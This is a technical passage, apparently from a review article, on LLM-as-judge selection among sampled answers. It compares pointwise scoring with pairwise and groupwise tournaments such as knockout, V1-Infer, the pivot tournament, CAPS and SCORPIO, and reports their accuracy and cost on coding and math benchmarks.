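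Selection doesn't need a scale that holds across questions anyway, only the right order within each one. If a judge is two points too generous to every answer to a question, the same sample still wins. For any strictly increasing function f that applies to all the samples,

$$\arg\max_i f(s_i) = \arg\max_i s_i$$

so the missing scale matters only if the judge's standard changes between samples for the same question. It may well do so, because each pointwise call starts afresh.

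But if these differences are random, averaging several scores per sample reduces them. If they persist, for example because the judge always marks down long programs, the problem is poor judgment rather than a missing scale. The 2023 results also count against the argument, since the scores PaLM-2 gave to TruthfulQA answers in isolation were much more comparable across questions than those it gave when comparing answers.

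A simpler explanation is that a comparison breaks ties. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers written by Llama models, with GPT-5 as the judge. When GPT-5 scored the two answers separately from 0 to 100, it gave them the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared them directly and could reply A, B or tie, it declared a tie in only 3.9%.

GPT-5's choices were also much more accurate than chance. In 3,662 pairs, it had given both answers the same score when rating them separately, although the reference scores favoured one. When it saw the two answers together, it picked a winner in nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the difference in quality was small to 94.1% when it was large. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart despite having scored them equally. Finer scoring can recover some of this information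 without comparing answers, as expected ratings did for GPT-4o.

Breaking a tie can also do harm. On the programming problem where Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave all sixteen of its own solutions full marks, pairwise judging ranked the only correct one last. The top-ranked solution was supposed to find numbers that appear in exactly one stretch of a list, but it counted every appearance, so it wrongly excluded a number that occurred twice in one stretch. Singh and colleagues suggest that when solutions look much alike, comparison can turn small differences in style into a ranking unrelated to correctness.

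A comparison can also show the judge where to look for an error. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) observe in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* that language models often overlook mistakes but can recognise them when told where they are. If two answers disagree, at least one contains an error, often near the point where they diverge.

A mathematics problem from Buvanesh and colleagues shows this happening. It asks for the smallest possible value of xyz, where x, y and z are positive numbers and

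$$x^{\log_2(yz)} = 2^8 \cdot 3^4, \quad y^{\log_2(zx)} = 2^9 \cdot 3^6, \quad z^{\log_2(xy)} = 2^5 \cdot 3^{10}$$

If a, b and c are the base-2 logarithms of x, y and z, the left-hand sides become a(b + c), b(c + a) and c(a + b). Reversing the signs of a, b and c leaves all three products unchanged, so the reciprocals of any solution are also a solution. One solution is x = 4, y = 8 and z = 18, with a product of 576. The other is 1/4, 1/8 and 1/18, so the correct answer is 1/576.

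GPT-OSS-20B wrote 128 solutions to one math problem. Forty-five reached the correct answer, 1/576, and 67 reached 576, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. The mistake is assuming at the start that x, y and z are all greater than 1, when they only have to be positive. Every later step can be correct, and 576 does satisfy the equations.

Buvanesh and colleagues had the same model judge one of the wrong solutions 20 times alone and 20 times in random groups of four. The solution scored 10 out of 10 in 19 of the 20 runs alone, averaging 9.95. In groups, it scored 1 or 2 in 17 of the 20 runs, averaging 2.60.

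In one of those groups, three solutions gave 576 and the fourth gave 1/576. The judge started with the conflict between the two answers, noted that a positive number can be less than 1, and checked that the smaller solution satisfied the equations. It then scored the three wrong solutions 1 and the correct one 10, whereas a majority vote would have chosen 576.

Breaking ties can't explain a fall from 9.95 to 2.60, because the judge reversed its verdict on whether the solution was correct. Repeating the isolated judgments more times wouldn't have helped either, since they were almost unanimous. The number of low ratings also fits the idea that disagreement between the answers exposed the error. About 86% of random groups containing this solution, or 17 in 20, would include at least one different final answer. However, Buvanesh and colleagues describe the contents of only one group, and they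 chose the problem as an illustration.

Seeing a second solution can also help a model notice something missing from the first. Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write and judge repairs to Django, a web framework. One bug report was about an error message that showed the wrong format for durations. Pointwise scoring selected a repair that added a help text but left the message unchanged, while comparison selected one that added a help text and changed the message. On another Django problem, comparison passed over a short repair that worked and chose a longer one that changed two files and broke something else, perhaps because it looked more thorough.

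Larger tests are also consistent with this explanation, but they don't separate it from other possible causes. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question and score each one alone many times. If the three best had nearly equal scores but different final answers, the model compared them in pairs, finding the points where they diverged and deciding which was right at each. This step raised the number of correct answers from 457 to 467 out of 500 on the MATH benchmark, from 125 to 135 out of 200 on LiveBench Math, and from 94 to 97 out of 140 on LiveBench's reasoning puzzles. On MATH the three best answers had an average score of nearly 90%, so some of the improvement may come simply from separating answers with near-equal scores.

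Finding a disagreement helps only if the judge can tell which answer is right. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult pairs of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers, one correct and one incorrect, and asked other models to pick the correct one, suggesting that they look for disagreements. GPT-4o picked correctly 43% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 84.5%. These models date from 2024, but the result may help explain why comparison made so little difference in 2023, when PaLM-2 and GPT-3 had to choose a letter without reasoning first.

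### What a comparison loses

The sample that wins a comparison may still be wrong, and a judge that outputs only the winner's letter can't indicate this, as it could with a pointwise score. Asking the judge to rate the samples helps, because it can then give them all low ratings.

Even these ratings depend on the other samples in the prompt. In the logarithm problem, 17 of the wrong solution's 20 group ratings were a 1 or a 2. The average was 2.60, so the other three must have averaged at least 6. A fixed pass mark of 5 would therefore have rejected the same text in most groups and accepted it at least once.

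Comparative scores are also harder to extend to a new sample. The system has to show the judge the new sample alongside some of the old ones, and the comparison may reveal an error that the old ones all share.

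## Turning comparisons into a single winner

A pool of n samples contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 120 pairs for 16 samples and 8,128 for 128. Judging every pair soon takes a lot of compute, and the judgments can be wrong or contradict each other.

In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, when a correct sample met an incorrect one, the majority vote chose the correct one between 78% and 92% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. Each match had five votes, most of them on a separate aspect such as logical soundness. GPT-5-mini judged samples from the larger GPT-5.2, and Gemini-2.5-Flash judged samples from Gemini-3.1-Pro.

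### Hidden strengths and circular verdicts

The Bradley–Terry model can turn a set of verdicts into a ranking. If samples i and j have strengths $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, the judge prefers sample i with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Two samples of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and if their strengths differ by 2, the stronger one has about an 88% chance. A program fits the model by finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. In the fitted model, each sample's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

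If every sample has been compared with every other equally often, fitted strengths and win counts rank the samples in the same order, so counting wins is enough. Fitting strengths becomes useful when some pairs are missing, because a win over a strong sample then counts for more than a win over a weak one.

Real verdicts don't always fit a single order. Take samples 1, 4 and 2 from the invented pool, with final answers of 46, 47 and 52. Suppose the judge prefers sample 1 to sample 4 because 100 doesn't belong in the count, sample 4 to sample 2 because sample 2 doesn't account for the overlap, and sample 2 to sample 1 because sample 2 is shorter and tidier. Each sample has one win and one loss, and no set of strengths fits all three verdicts. The model's best fit gives the three samples equal strengths.

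Probabilities can break such a tie. Suppose the judge gives sample 1 a 90% chance of beating sample 4, sample 4 an 80% chance of beating sample 2, and sample 2 a 60% chance of beating sample 1. Adding up each sample's probabilities gives 1.3 for sample 1, 0.9 for sample 4 and 0.8 for sample 2, so sample 1, the right answer, wins. The verdicts are still inconsistent. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1 imply odds of 36 to 1 that sample 1 beats sample 2, which is a 97% chance, but the judge put it at 40%.

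In the aspect-wise experiments, a single judge's preferences were consistent in 89% to 98% of triples. Coin tosses would already give 75%, because only two of the eight possible outcomes of three verdicts are circular. Eight samples contain 56 triples, so even at 95% consistency, a typical pool has about three inconsistent triples.

### Round-robin and knockout

The most thorough method is a round-robin, in which every sample is compared with every other and the one with the most wins is chosen. With sixteen samples, each is compared fifteen times, so one wrong judgment has little effect. All the comparisons can run at the same time because none depends on another's result. Kwok and colleagues describe a version that adds up probabilities, as in the example above, instead of whole wins.

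A single-elimination knockout needs far fewer comparisons. The program pairs the samples, keeps the winner of each match, and repeats until one is left. Every match removes one sample, so n samples take n − 1 matches, or fifteen for sixteen samples. If a round has an odd number of samples, one advances without a match.

The weakness is that a single wrong verdict can remove the best sample, and the draw can decide the winner. In the circular example, whichever sample sits out the first match wins. If sample 4 sits out, for instance, sample 2 beats sample 1 and then loses to sample 4.

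A knockout can be reliable even when individual matches often pick the wrong answer. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* cites a theorem from *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Yanxi Chen and colleagues, 2025). It shows that the chance of a wrong final choice can fall towards zero under certain assumptions, including that the generator has some chance of writing a correct sample and that the judge compares samples better than chance.

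A short calculation shows why these two conditions matter. Suppose each sample entering a round is correct with probability f, and a correct sample beats an incorrect one with probability q. If all the errors are independent, the winner of a match is correct with probability

$$f' = f^2 + 2f(1-f)q = f + (2q-1)f(1-f)$$

The first form adds the matches between two correct samples to the mixed matches that the correct sample wins. The second form shows that every round improves the odds if f is above zero and q is above one half.

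When q is 0.85 and pass@1 is 50%, a knockout among sixteen samples picks a correct one about 97% of the time. When pass@1 is 10%, it does so 56% of the time, while a perfect selector would reach 81%. If only one sample is correct, it has to win four matches in a row, which happens about half the time (0.85⁴ = 0.52).

The assumptions are least likely to hold on hard questions. If a judge tends to prefer one particular wrong answer, q is below one half for that question, and each round makes the result worse. Judging each match several times and taking the majority helps only if the judge is right more often than not and doesn't make the same errors each time.

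The aspect-wise experiments tested such repetition with pools of eight samples. Across the eight model-benchmark pairs scored by accuracy, asking a general "which solution is better?" five times per match instead of once raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. Replacing the five repeats with five different judge prompts raised it by another 2.0 to 13.3 points. This is probably because the repeats shared many of their mistakes, although the different prompts were also more specific and may have been better instructions.

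The same experiments measured how much the draw affects accuracy. On 93 problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), five random draws for GPT-5.2's samples gave accuracies from 36.6% to 40.9%. The paper treats this variation as small compared with the differences between methods. But the worst draw was only as accurate as having the same judges approve or reject each sample alone.

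Tournament formats that let a sample stay in after a loss did not clearly do better than a knockout. With eight samples, a knockout takes 7 matches. A Swiss tournament, which eliminates nobody and matches samples with similar records, takes 12. Double elimination, which drops a sample after two losses, takes 14 or 15. On 300 chess questions that asked for a legal destination square, GPT-5.2's samples scored 70.0% with the knockout, 70.3% with the Swiss format and 72.3% with double elimination. On another 300 positions, where the task was to find the best move, the knockout came first and double elimination last.

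How much a better tournament could help depends on the benchmark. With sixteen samples from GPT-5.2, the knockout passed over an available correct sample on one of the 93 HMMT problems (1.1%). On another 57.0% of the problems, none of the samples was correct. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the knockout missed an available correct sample 12.7% of the time.

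### Spending comparisons near the top

Between 15 comparisons and 120 there is room for methods that concentrate on the samples most likely to win. V1-Infer, the selection algorithm of Singh and colleagues, is a Swiss tournament that also takes account of how clear each win was. The gap between the judge's two ratings on the ten-point scale, $r_i$ and $r_j$, sets the weight of the comparison:

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ \tau\right)$$

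The floor τ is 0.1, so even a tie counts a little. A sample's score is its win rate, with each match counted according to its weight:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j v_{ij}\,w_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

The sums run over the opponents that sample i has met, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If a sample wins one match 9 to 2 and loses another 5 to 6, the matches have weights of 0.78 and 0.11. The sample's score is then 0.875, compared with a plain win rate of 0.5.

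The formula takes no account of how good the opponents were. A sample with two wins over hopeless rivals scores 1, and so does a sample with two wins over the best in the pool. V1-Infer has to deal with this through its choice of pairs, which it makes in two phases:

1. **Coverage.** The program pairs the samples at random. It then gives every sample with fewer than two comparisons another opponent, choosing the available one with the closest score.
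2. **Swiss refinement.** The program sorts the samples by score and works down the list. It matches each free sample with the closest-scoring free sample among the next eight, and prefers a new pairing if two are equally close. After each round it updates the scores and sorts again, until the budget runs out.

Singh and colleagues set the budget at one, two or three comparisons per sample. With sixteen samples, the first phase uses about sixteen comparisons, so the smallest budget leaves almost none for the second phase. The largest budget, 48 comparisons, leaves about 32, enough for four more rounds of eight.

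The preference for matching samples of similar strength comes from the Bradley–Terry model. If one sample wins with probability p, the information a match gives about the difference in strength is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one sample has a 90% chance of winning. But two samples can be close in strength because both are correct, and a match between them doesn't help find a correct answer.

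The Probabilistic Pivot Tournament of Kwok and colleagues chooses a few strong samples and measures all the others against them. It has three steps:

1. The program arranges the samples in a random ring, and the judge compares each with its two neighbours.
2. The k samples with the best average results become the pivots.
3. Every other sample meets every pivot, and the pivots meet each other. The sample with the highest average over all its matches wins.

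A sample that does badly in the ring by chance can still win because it is then compared with every pivot, whereas a knockout would eliminate it. The average also keeps pivots from gaining an advantage just because they are compared more often.

Kwok and colleagues rescale the judge's expected ratings from 0 to 1 and use them as strengths in the Bradley–Terry formula. Since the difference between two ratings can't exceed 1, even the clearest win counts as only 0.73 and the clearest loss as 0.27. The formula is nearly linear within that range, so the method in effect ranks samples by their average winning margin.

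The number of comparisons is at most

$$N + k(N-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

For sixteen samples and four pivots, this comes to 16 + 48 + 6 = 70 comparisons. The program skips pairs it has already compared in the ring, so it actually makes between 62 and 65.

### Partial views and random groups

Another way to save money is to change how much text the judge reads. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CAPS*, start with excerpts and save the full text for the strongest samples:

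1. The program merges samples with the same final answer or, for code, the same syntactic structure, and keeps one from each cluster. A common wrong answer then has only one entry in the tournament.
2. It sorts the remaining samples by cluster size and matches the first with the last, the second with the second last, and so on. The judge sees roughly the first 20 lines of each program, or a final answer with about 300 tokens of reasoning. The loser of each match drops out.
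3. The survivors play matches with the full text until four are left.
4. The four finalists play a round-robin with the full text, and the one with the best weighted win rate becomes the answer.

An optional rescue step lets one eliminated sample back in if its score was close to that of the weakest finalist. The allowed gap is wider for a sample whose answer was unique, since a rare correct answer may look odd in an excerpt. A rescue adds four full comparisons to the final round-robin.

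If sixteen samples include no duplicates, the method makes eight comparisons of excerpts and ten of full samples. If an excerpt comparison uses a fraction ρ of the compute of a full one, the total is equivalent to 10 + 8ρ full comparisons. Lin and colleagues measured ρ between 0.10 and 0.15, which gives a total of about 11.

Buvanesh and colleagues put more text into each call instead. SCORPIO, the method that uses their groupwise prompt, shuffles the samples and splits them into groups of K for the judge to rate. It repeats this M times with new random groups and averages each sample's ratings:

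$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r_{i,m}$$

The sample with the highest average rating wins. Averages can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but a sample's ratings still depend on the other samples in its groups, which is one reason to redraw the groups each time. Rating N samples M times each in groups of K takes MN/K calls, which can all run at once because no sample is eliminated along the way.

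### What sixteen samples cost

The table counts each comparison once, in one order and with one judgment. A "sample read" is one full sample in one prompt, so a pairwise call counts as two.

| Method | Judge calls | Samples read | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 120 | 240 | 1 |
| Knockout | 15 | 30 | 4 |
| V1-Infer, triple budget | 48 | 96 | about 6 |
| Pivot tournament, four pivots | up to 70 | up to 140 | 2 |
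| CAPS, four finalists | 18, equal to about 11 full comparisons | about 22 | 3 |
| SCORPIO, groups of four, one round | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| SCORPIO, groups of four, six rounds | 24 | 96 | 1 |

Counting only calls understates the compute that groupwise judging uses, since a group of four has twice as much sample text as a pair. Six rounds of SCORPIO take half as many calls as V1-Infer at triple budget, but the judge reads 96 samples in both, counting repeats. The advantage of SCORPIO is that each call compares a sample with three others instead of one. Over six rounds, each sample is compared with others 18 times, while in V1-Infer the average is six.

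Buvanesh and colleagues therefore measure cost in dollars. If a judge call has $v_{\text{in}}$ input tokens and $v_{\text{out}}$ output tokens on average, at prices $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ per million, the judging costs

$$\frac{1}{10^6}\cdot\frac{MN}{K}\left(p_{\text{in}}v_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}v_{\text{out}}\right)$$

The prices used for GPT-OSS-20B were $0.03 for input and $0.10 for output. Because output costs more than three times as much as input, larger groups save money if the judge writes less than twice as much reasoning for four samples as for two.

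In practice, systems often judge each pair more than once. The aspect-wise knockout uses five judges, each comparing the two samples in both orders, so fifteen matches take 150 calls. Kwok and colleagues normally judge each pair eight times on each of three criteria, which turns 70 comparisons into 1,680 judgments. Some of the methods that need the fewest comparisons, such as a knockout, are slower because each round has to wait for the previous one to finish.

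### Results against each other

The choice of tournament seems to matter much less than using one at all. Kwok and colleagues compared several methods on 20 attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate judge.

| Method | Pairs judged over all tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (pass@1) | – | 52.64% |
| V1-Infer, budget of 1 × N | 1,400 | 64.64% |
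| V1-Infer, budget of 3 × N | 4,200 | 65.62% |
| V1-Infer, budget of 5 × N | 7,000 | 65.85% |
| V1-Infer, budget of 7 × N | 9,800 | 65.53% |
| Pivot tournament, 1 pivot | 2,570 | 65.83% |
| Pivot tournament, 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.17% |
| Pivot tournament, 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.13% |
| Round-robin | 13,111 | 67.42% |

The method with the fewest comparisons gained 12.0 points over no selection, and the full round-robin added only 2.8 more with nine times as many comparisons. The pivot tournament with three pivots beat the best V1-Infer result with fewer pairs, but only by 0.32 points, less than a third of one task. A clearer difference is that the pivot tournament kept improving as its budget grew, while V1-Infer stopped improving at around 66%.

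Kwok and colleagues also report that their method beat V1-Infer by two points on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, and by four points on the AIME mathematics contest, and tied with it on HMMT. Their method had a budget of twice the number of samples, compared with three times for V1-Infer. But it also uses expected ratings instead of written ones, so the lead may not be due to the tournament.

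Lin and colleagues tested CAPS against V1-Infer at triple budget. Four open-weight models each wrote 16 answers per problem and judged their own answers on three coding benchmarks and two math contests. CAPS did better in 14 of the 20 model-test pairs and averaged 48.2%, compared with 46.5% for V1-Infer.

The evidence for CAPS comes from the coding tests, where it won ten of twelve. On mathematics each method won four times, and every difference was about 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30. CAPS used 25.4% as many judge input tokens as V1-Infer on code and 50.4% as many on mathematics, where the full samples are shorter, so excerpts save less.

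CAPS's lead also grew with the number of samples. With Qwen3-14B on LiveCodeBench, the two methods tied at eight samples, but CAPS led by 0.8 points at 16 and 2.3 at 32. This fits the idea that a Swiss tournament uses many of its comparisons on samples that have no chance of winning.

Removing one part of CAPS at a time shows how much each part contributes to its accuracy. Without the rescue step, Qwen3-14B lost 2.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.6 on CodeContests, another set of programming problems. Using the full text throughout added only 0.6 points on each benchmark. By the formula, that takes 18 full comparisons instead of about 11, although Lin and colleagues put the increase at roughly fourfold.

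Excerpts are not always enough. On AIME problems, when one sample in a pair was correct and the other was not, Qwen3-4B-Instruct chose the correct one in 82.4% of the pairs it saw under V1-Infer but 73.5% of those under CAPS, and CAPS performed worse overall on that test. Lin and colleagues suggest measuring this accuracy on a small set of problems before choosing the method.

Accuracy must be interpreted carefully because the two methods also give the judge different pairs. On one LiveCodeBench test, the same model's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 79.0% under CAPS, even though it was given less text. This is most likely because CAPS matches strong samples with weak ones, which makes the verdicts easier.

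Buvanesh and colleagues compared SCORPIO with V1-Infer and repeated pointwise scoring on much larger pools of 128 samples per problem. Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B judged their own samples. On HMMT and a set of logic puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of the better alternative, and it matched that alternative's best accuracy for 17% to 41% less money. On LiveCodeBench, all three methods reached about the same accuracy, but SCORPIO cost 18% less with GPT-OSS-20B.

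SCORPIO's best accuracy with GPT-OSS-20B was 8 points higher than the pivot tournament's on HMMT. On LiveCodeBench, it matched the pivot tournament's accuracy with about two thirds of the compute. Buvanesh and colleagues gave both methods a single judging criterion to make the test fair, whereas Kwok and colleagues normally run the pivot tournament with three separate criteria.

No test compares CAPS, SCORPIO and the pivot tournament on the same pool of samples, and combining results from different papers is risky. GPT-OSS-20B with V1-Infer solved 73.3% of the CodeContests problems in Singh and colleagues' experiments but only 30.9% in Lin and colleagues', although both teams used 16 samples and a triple budget. The 42-point gap must come largely from how each team generated or graded the samples, and it is far larger than any difference between tournaments.

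### Close rivals or random pairs

Researchers disagree most about which samples to compare with each other. Singh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B write and judge 16 solutions to each of 131 LiveCodeBench problems, with 48 comparisons per problem. Pairing closely ranked solutions gave an accuracy of 76.3%, while random pairing gave 72.5%, a difference of five problems.

Buvanesh and colleagues found an advantage for random pairs. They used the same model and the same 131 problems, plus HMMT, but with 128 samples per problem. To test the pairing alone, they ran SCORPIO with groups of two. As compute increased, its rankings stabilized across runs faster than V1-Infer's. They think this is because close matches are harder to judge, so the verdicts vary more.

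These results can both be true. Singh and colleagues measured how often the top choice was correct, while Buvanesh and colleagues measured how consistently correct and incorrect samples were ordered relative to each other across the whole pool. Much of that order doesn't affect which sample wins. V1-Infer's rankings on LiveCodeBench were less stable, but they were not clearly less accurate, because it also made fewer persistent errors there.

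The way each method combines verdicts may also matter. V1-Infer's win rate depends on the opponents, so a weak sample can look good if random pairing gives it weak opponents. SCORPIO averages ratings, and a rating of 3 is still low even if the other sample got a 2. Random pairing may therefore distort a win rate more than an average. Neither team tested both pairing rules with both ways of combining verdicts.

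Lin and colleagues report a much worse result for random pairs. In three coding tests, choosing an answer by 48 random comparisons with the full text did slightly worse than taking the first sample. For Qwen3-14B on CodeContests, random pairing scored 20.6%, the first sample 21.7%, and V1-Infer 30.9%.

This is hard to reconcile with the judges' accuracy. In the coding tests for which Lin and colleagues give a figure, the models chose the correct sample in about 70% to 80% of the mixed pairs that V1-Infer showed them. Six verdicts per sample at that accuracy should do clearly better than a blind choice. Random pairing also came within four points of V1-Infer in the test by Singh and colleagues. The three results from Lin and colleagues are therefore weak evidence against random pairing.

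CAPS uses neither rule in its first round, where it matches strong samples with weak ones. Replacing those matches with random ones lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.1 on CodeContests. Close matches make little sense in this round because the judge sees only an excerpt and the loser drops out, so matching two good samples would remove one of them. A lopsided match is easier to judge and usually removes the weaker sample.

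## What direct tests of the two formats found

Most of the tournaments in the last section did better than a random pick, but that doesn't show that comparing samples works better than scoring each one alone. To test that, researchers have to give the same samples to the same judge in both formats. They should also give both formats about the same amount of computation, but few tests do this.

### Models that judge their own samples

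Singh and colleagues tested both formats by having each model judge its own samples. For coding and mathematics, each model wrote 16 solutions per problem, then either rated each solution once or ran up to 48 pairwise comparisons. The table shows the gains from pairwise judging as numbers of problems.

| Model | Test | Problems in test | Gain in points | Gain in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | CodeContests | 165 | 7.3 | 12 |
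| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | CodeContests | 165 | 6.7 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | LiveCodeBench v5 | 279 | 8.6 | 24 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | LiveCodeBench v5 | 279 | 4.3 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | HMMT 2025 | 30 | 10.0 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | HMMT 2025 | 30 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 5.0 | 15 |

On CodeContests, for example, GPT-OSS-20B went from 66.1% to 73.3%. The coding results are more convincing than the largest gain, which was ten points on a contest of 30 problems. That gain is one of the weakest results because it amounts to only three problems.

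Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of the 300 real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite. It then judged the patches using only the bug report and the changed lines, without running any code. The first patches it wrote fixed 79 bugs, those chosen by scoring each patch alone fixed 85, and those chosen by comparing patches in pairs fixed 100.

Singh and colleagues print both rankings of the patches for five of these bugs. Each pointwise ranking begins with a run of three to six patches in numerical order, as would happen if those patches tied for the top score and the program listed them in their original order. In all five cases, the patch that pairwise judging chose was in that run. It worked in three cases where the first patch in the run didn't, and failed in one where the first patch worked. In the fifth case, both worked. So comparison seems mostly to have chosen among patches that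 scoring had left tied, which may explain why scoring gained so little.

One of the five bugs was a crash in the plotting library Matplotlib when it drew empty text. Two patches added the same check before the same line of code, but one left that line unindented, which is an error in Python. Pointwise scoring chose the patch with the error, and pairwise judging chose the other. The missing indent is easy to overlook in a single patch, but it is the main difference when the two patches are compared.

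### The same number of calls

Sixteen ratings take far fewer model calls than 48 comparisons, so Singh and colleagues also ran a test that gave each format 64 calls per problem. The pairwise format used 16 calls to write solutions and 48 to compare them, while the pointwise format used 32 to write solutions and 32 to rate them. Averaged over the coding benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached about 45% with pairwise judging and about 33% with pointwise scoring.

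This is a large difference, but an equal number of calls doesn't mean equal computation. Each pairwise call contains two solutions, so the judge read 96 solutions in the pairwise format and 32 in the pointwise format. However, the pointwise format required the model to write 16 more solutions, which can take a lot of computation if the model reasons at length.

Doubling the pool was also a poor use of the pointwise format's extra calls. If a judge gives most samples full marks, a larger pool mainly adds more ties. Scoring the original 16 solutions three times each would have made a stronger baseline, because averaging the scores breaks ties. When Buvanesh and colleagues repeated the pointwise scoring, it did about as well as comparison on LiveCodeBench, but not on HMMT or logic puzzles. So part of the advantage that Singh and colleagues found for comparison on code may be due to testing many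 pairwise judgments against a single round of scores.

Singh and colleagues also used the two formats in a longer procedure called recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly combines groups of its own solutions into new ones. After every two rounds, the same model ranks the 16 current solutions and keeps the best eight for further combination. On AIME 2025, pairwise ranking brought accuracy to 93.3%, or 28 of 30 problems, in less time than plain aggregation needed for a similar result. Progress was slower with pointwise ranking than with no ranking. A poor ranking does more damage here than in a single selection, because the discarded solutions can't contribute to later rounds.

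### A second team's results

Lin and colleagues included pointwise scoring in their test of CAPS against V1-Infer. Four models judged their own samples on five benchmarks, for a total of 20 settings. The team took the prompts for pointwise scoring and V1-Infer from Singh and colleagues. The table shows the four models' average accuracy on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | First sample | Pointwise | V1-Infer | CAPS |
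|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 37.1% | 40.0% | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.0% | 47.7% | 53.1% | 53.4% |
| CodeContests | 19.0% | 21.9% | 27.6% | 31.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 54.5% | 57.5% | 63.4% | 65.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 33.1% | 35.8% | 43.3% | 41.7% |

Both comparative methods beat pointwise scoring in all 20 settings, V1-Infer by 3.4 to 10.0 points and CAPS by 3.3 to 11.8. Comparison also beat pointwise scoring in the earlier test.

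The size of the lead is less certain because the gains from pointwise scoring are oddly similar. It beat the first sample by 2.5 to 3.4 points with every model and benchmark. Chance alone should make the gains vary more than that, especially on contests where one problem is worth 3.3 points.

On AIME, Qwen3-4B-Thinking picked the correct sample in only 33.3% of the mixed pairs it judged under V1-Infer, which is worse than guessing, yet V1-Infer raised its accuracy on the contest from 43.7% to 53.3%. A judge that preferred wrong answers should have made the selection worse. Ties might explain the discrepancy if they count as wrong picks.

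### Separate approval and comparison

Both of those tests used a general question about correctness. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* instead used its five aspect prompts in both formats, with eight samples per problem. In the separate format, the model used each prompt to approve or reject one sample at a time, and the sample with the most approvals won. In the comparative format, the model used the prompts to vote on each match of a knockout tournament.

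In one experiment, the model that wrote the samples also judged them:

| Test | Problems | Gemini 2.5 Flash: separate | Gemini 2.5 Flash: comparison | GPT-5-mini: separate | GPT-5-mini: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2026 | 150 | 84.7% | 90.0% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| HMMT 2025–2026 | 93 | 32.3% | 38.7% | 29.0% | 35.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 300 | 10.3% | 13.3% | 10.7% | 11.3% |
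| Legal chess squares | 300 | 62.0% | 73.0% | 49.0% | 53.3% |

Comparing answers beat scoring each one alone in all eight tests, by between two and 33 problems. These tests are larger than the 30-problem contests, so the mathematics results here are more reliable than those of Singh and colleagues.

The comparative format also did better in every test where a different model did the judging. GPT-5-mini judged samples from GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged samples from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper reports ten 95% intervals for the format's lead over separate approval on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro samples, and seven of them exclude zero. The exceptions are the two HMMT results and Gemini's AIME result, where 97% of the answers were already right.

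The separate format had two handicaps. Five yes-or-no verdicts can produce only six totals, so at least two of the eight samples must tie. It also used less computation, making 40 calls with one sample each, while the knockout made 70 calls with two each. According to the paper, the knockout used up to about four times as many input tokens.

Comparison isn't enough by itself. The next table adds the knockout that asked only "which solution is better?", five times per match.

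| Generator and test | Separate approval by aspect | General comparison, five votes | Comparison by aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, AIME | 78.0% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 36.6% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5.2, Humanity's Last Exam | 12.7% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2, legal chess squares | 62.0% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | 96.7% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | 50.5% | 49.5% | 54.8% |
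| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 46.3% | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, legal chess squares | 97.3% | 96.7% | 98.7% |

The general comparison did worse than separate approval in all eight rows, although it used more computation. On GPT-5.2's AIME answers, it was nearly nine points behind. Asking a good set of questions about each sample alone can therefore work better than comparing two samples with a general question. The experiment didn't test a general question on single samples, so it can't show whether comparison would win if both formats used one.

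The paper also tested a task without a single right answer, choosing White's best move in 300 chess positions. A chess engine scored each chosen move on a scale where a lead of 1 is worth about one extra pawn. Comparison by aspect beat separate approval by 0.11 pawns for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.13 for GPT-5.2 and 0.54 for Qwen3-8B.

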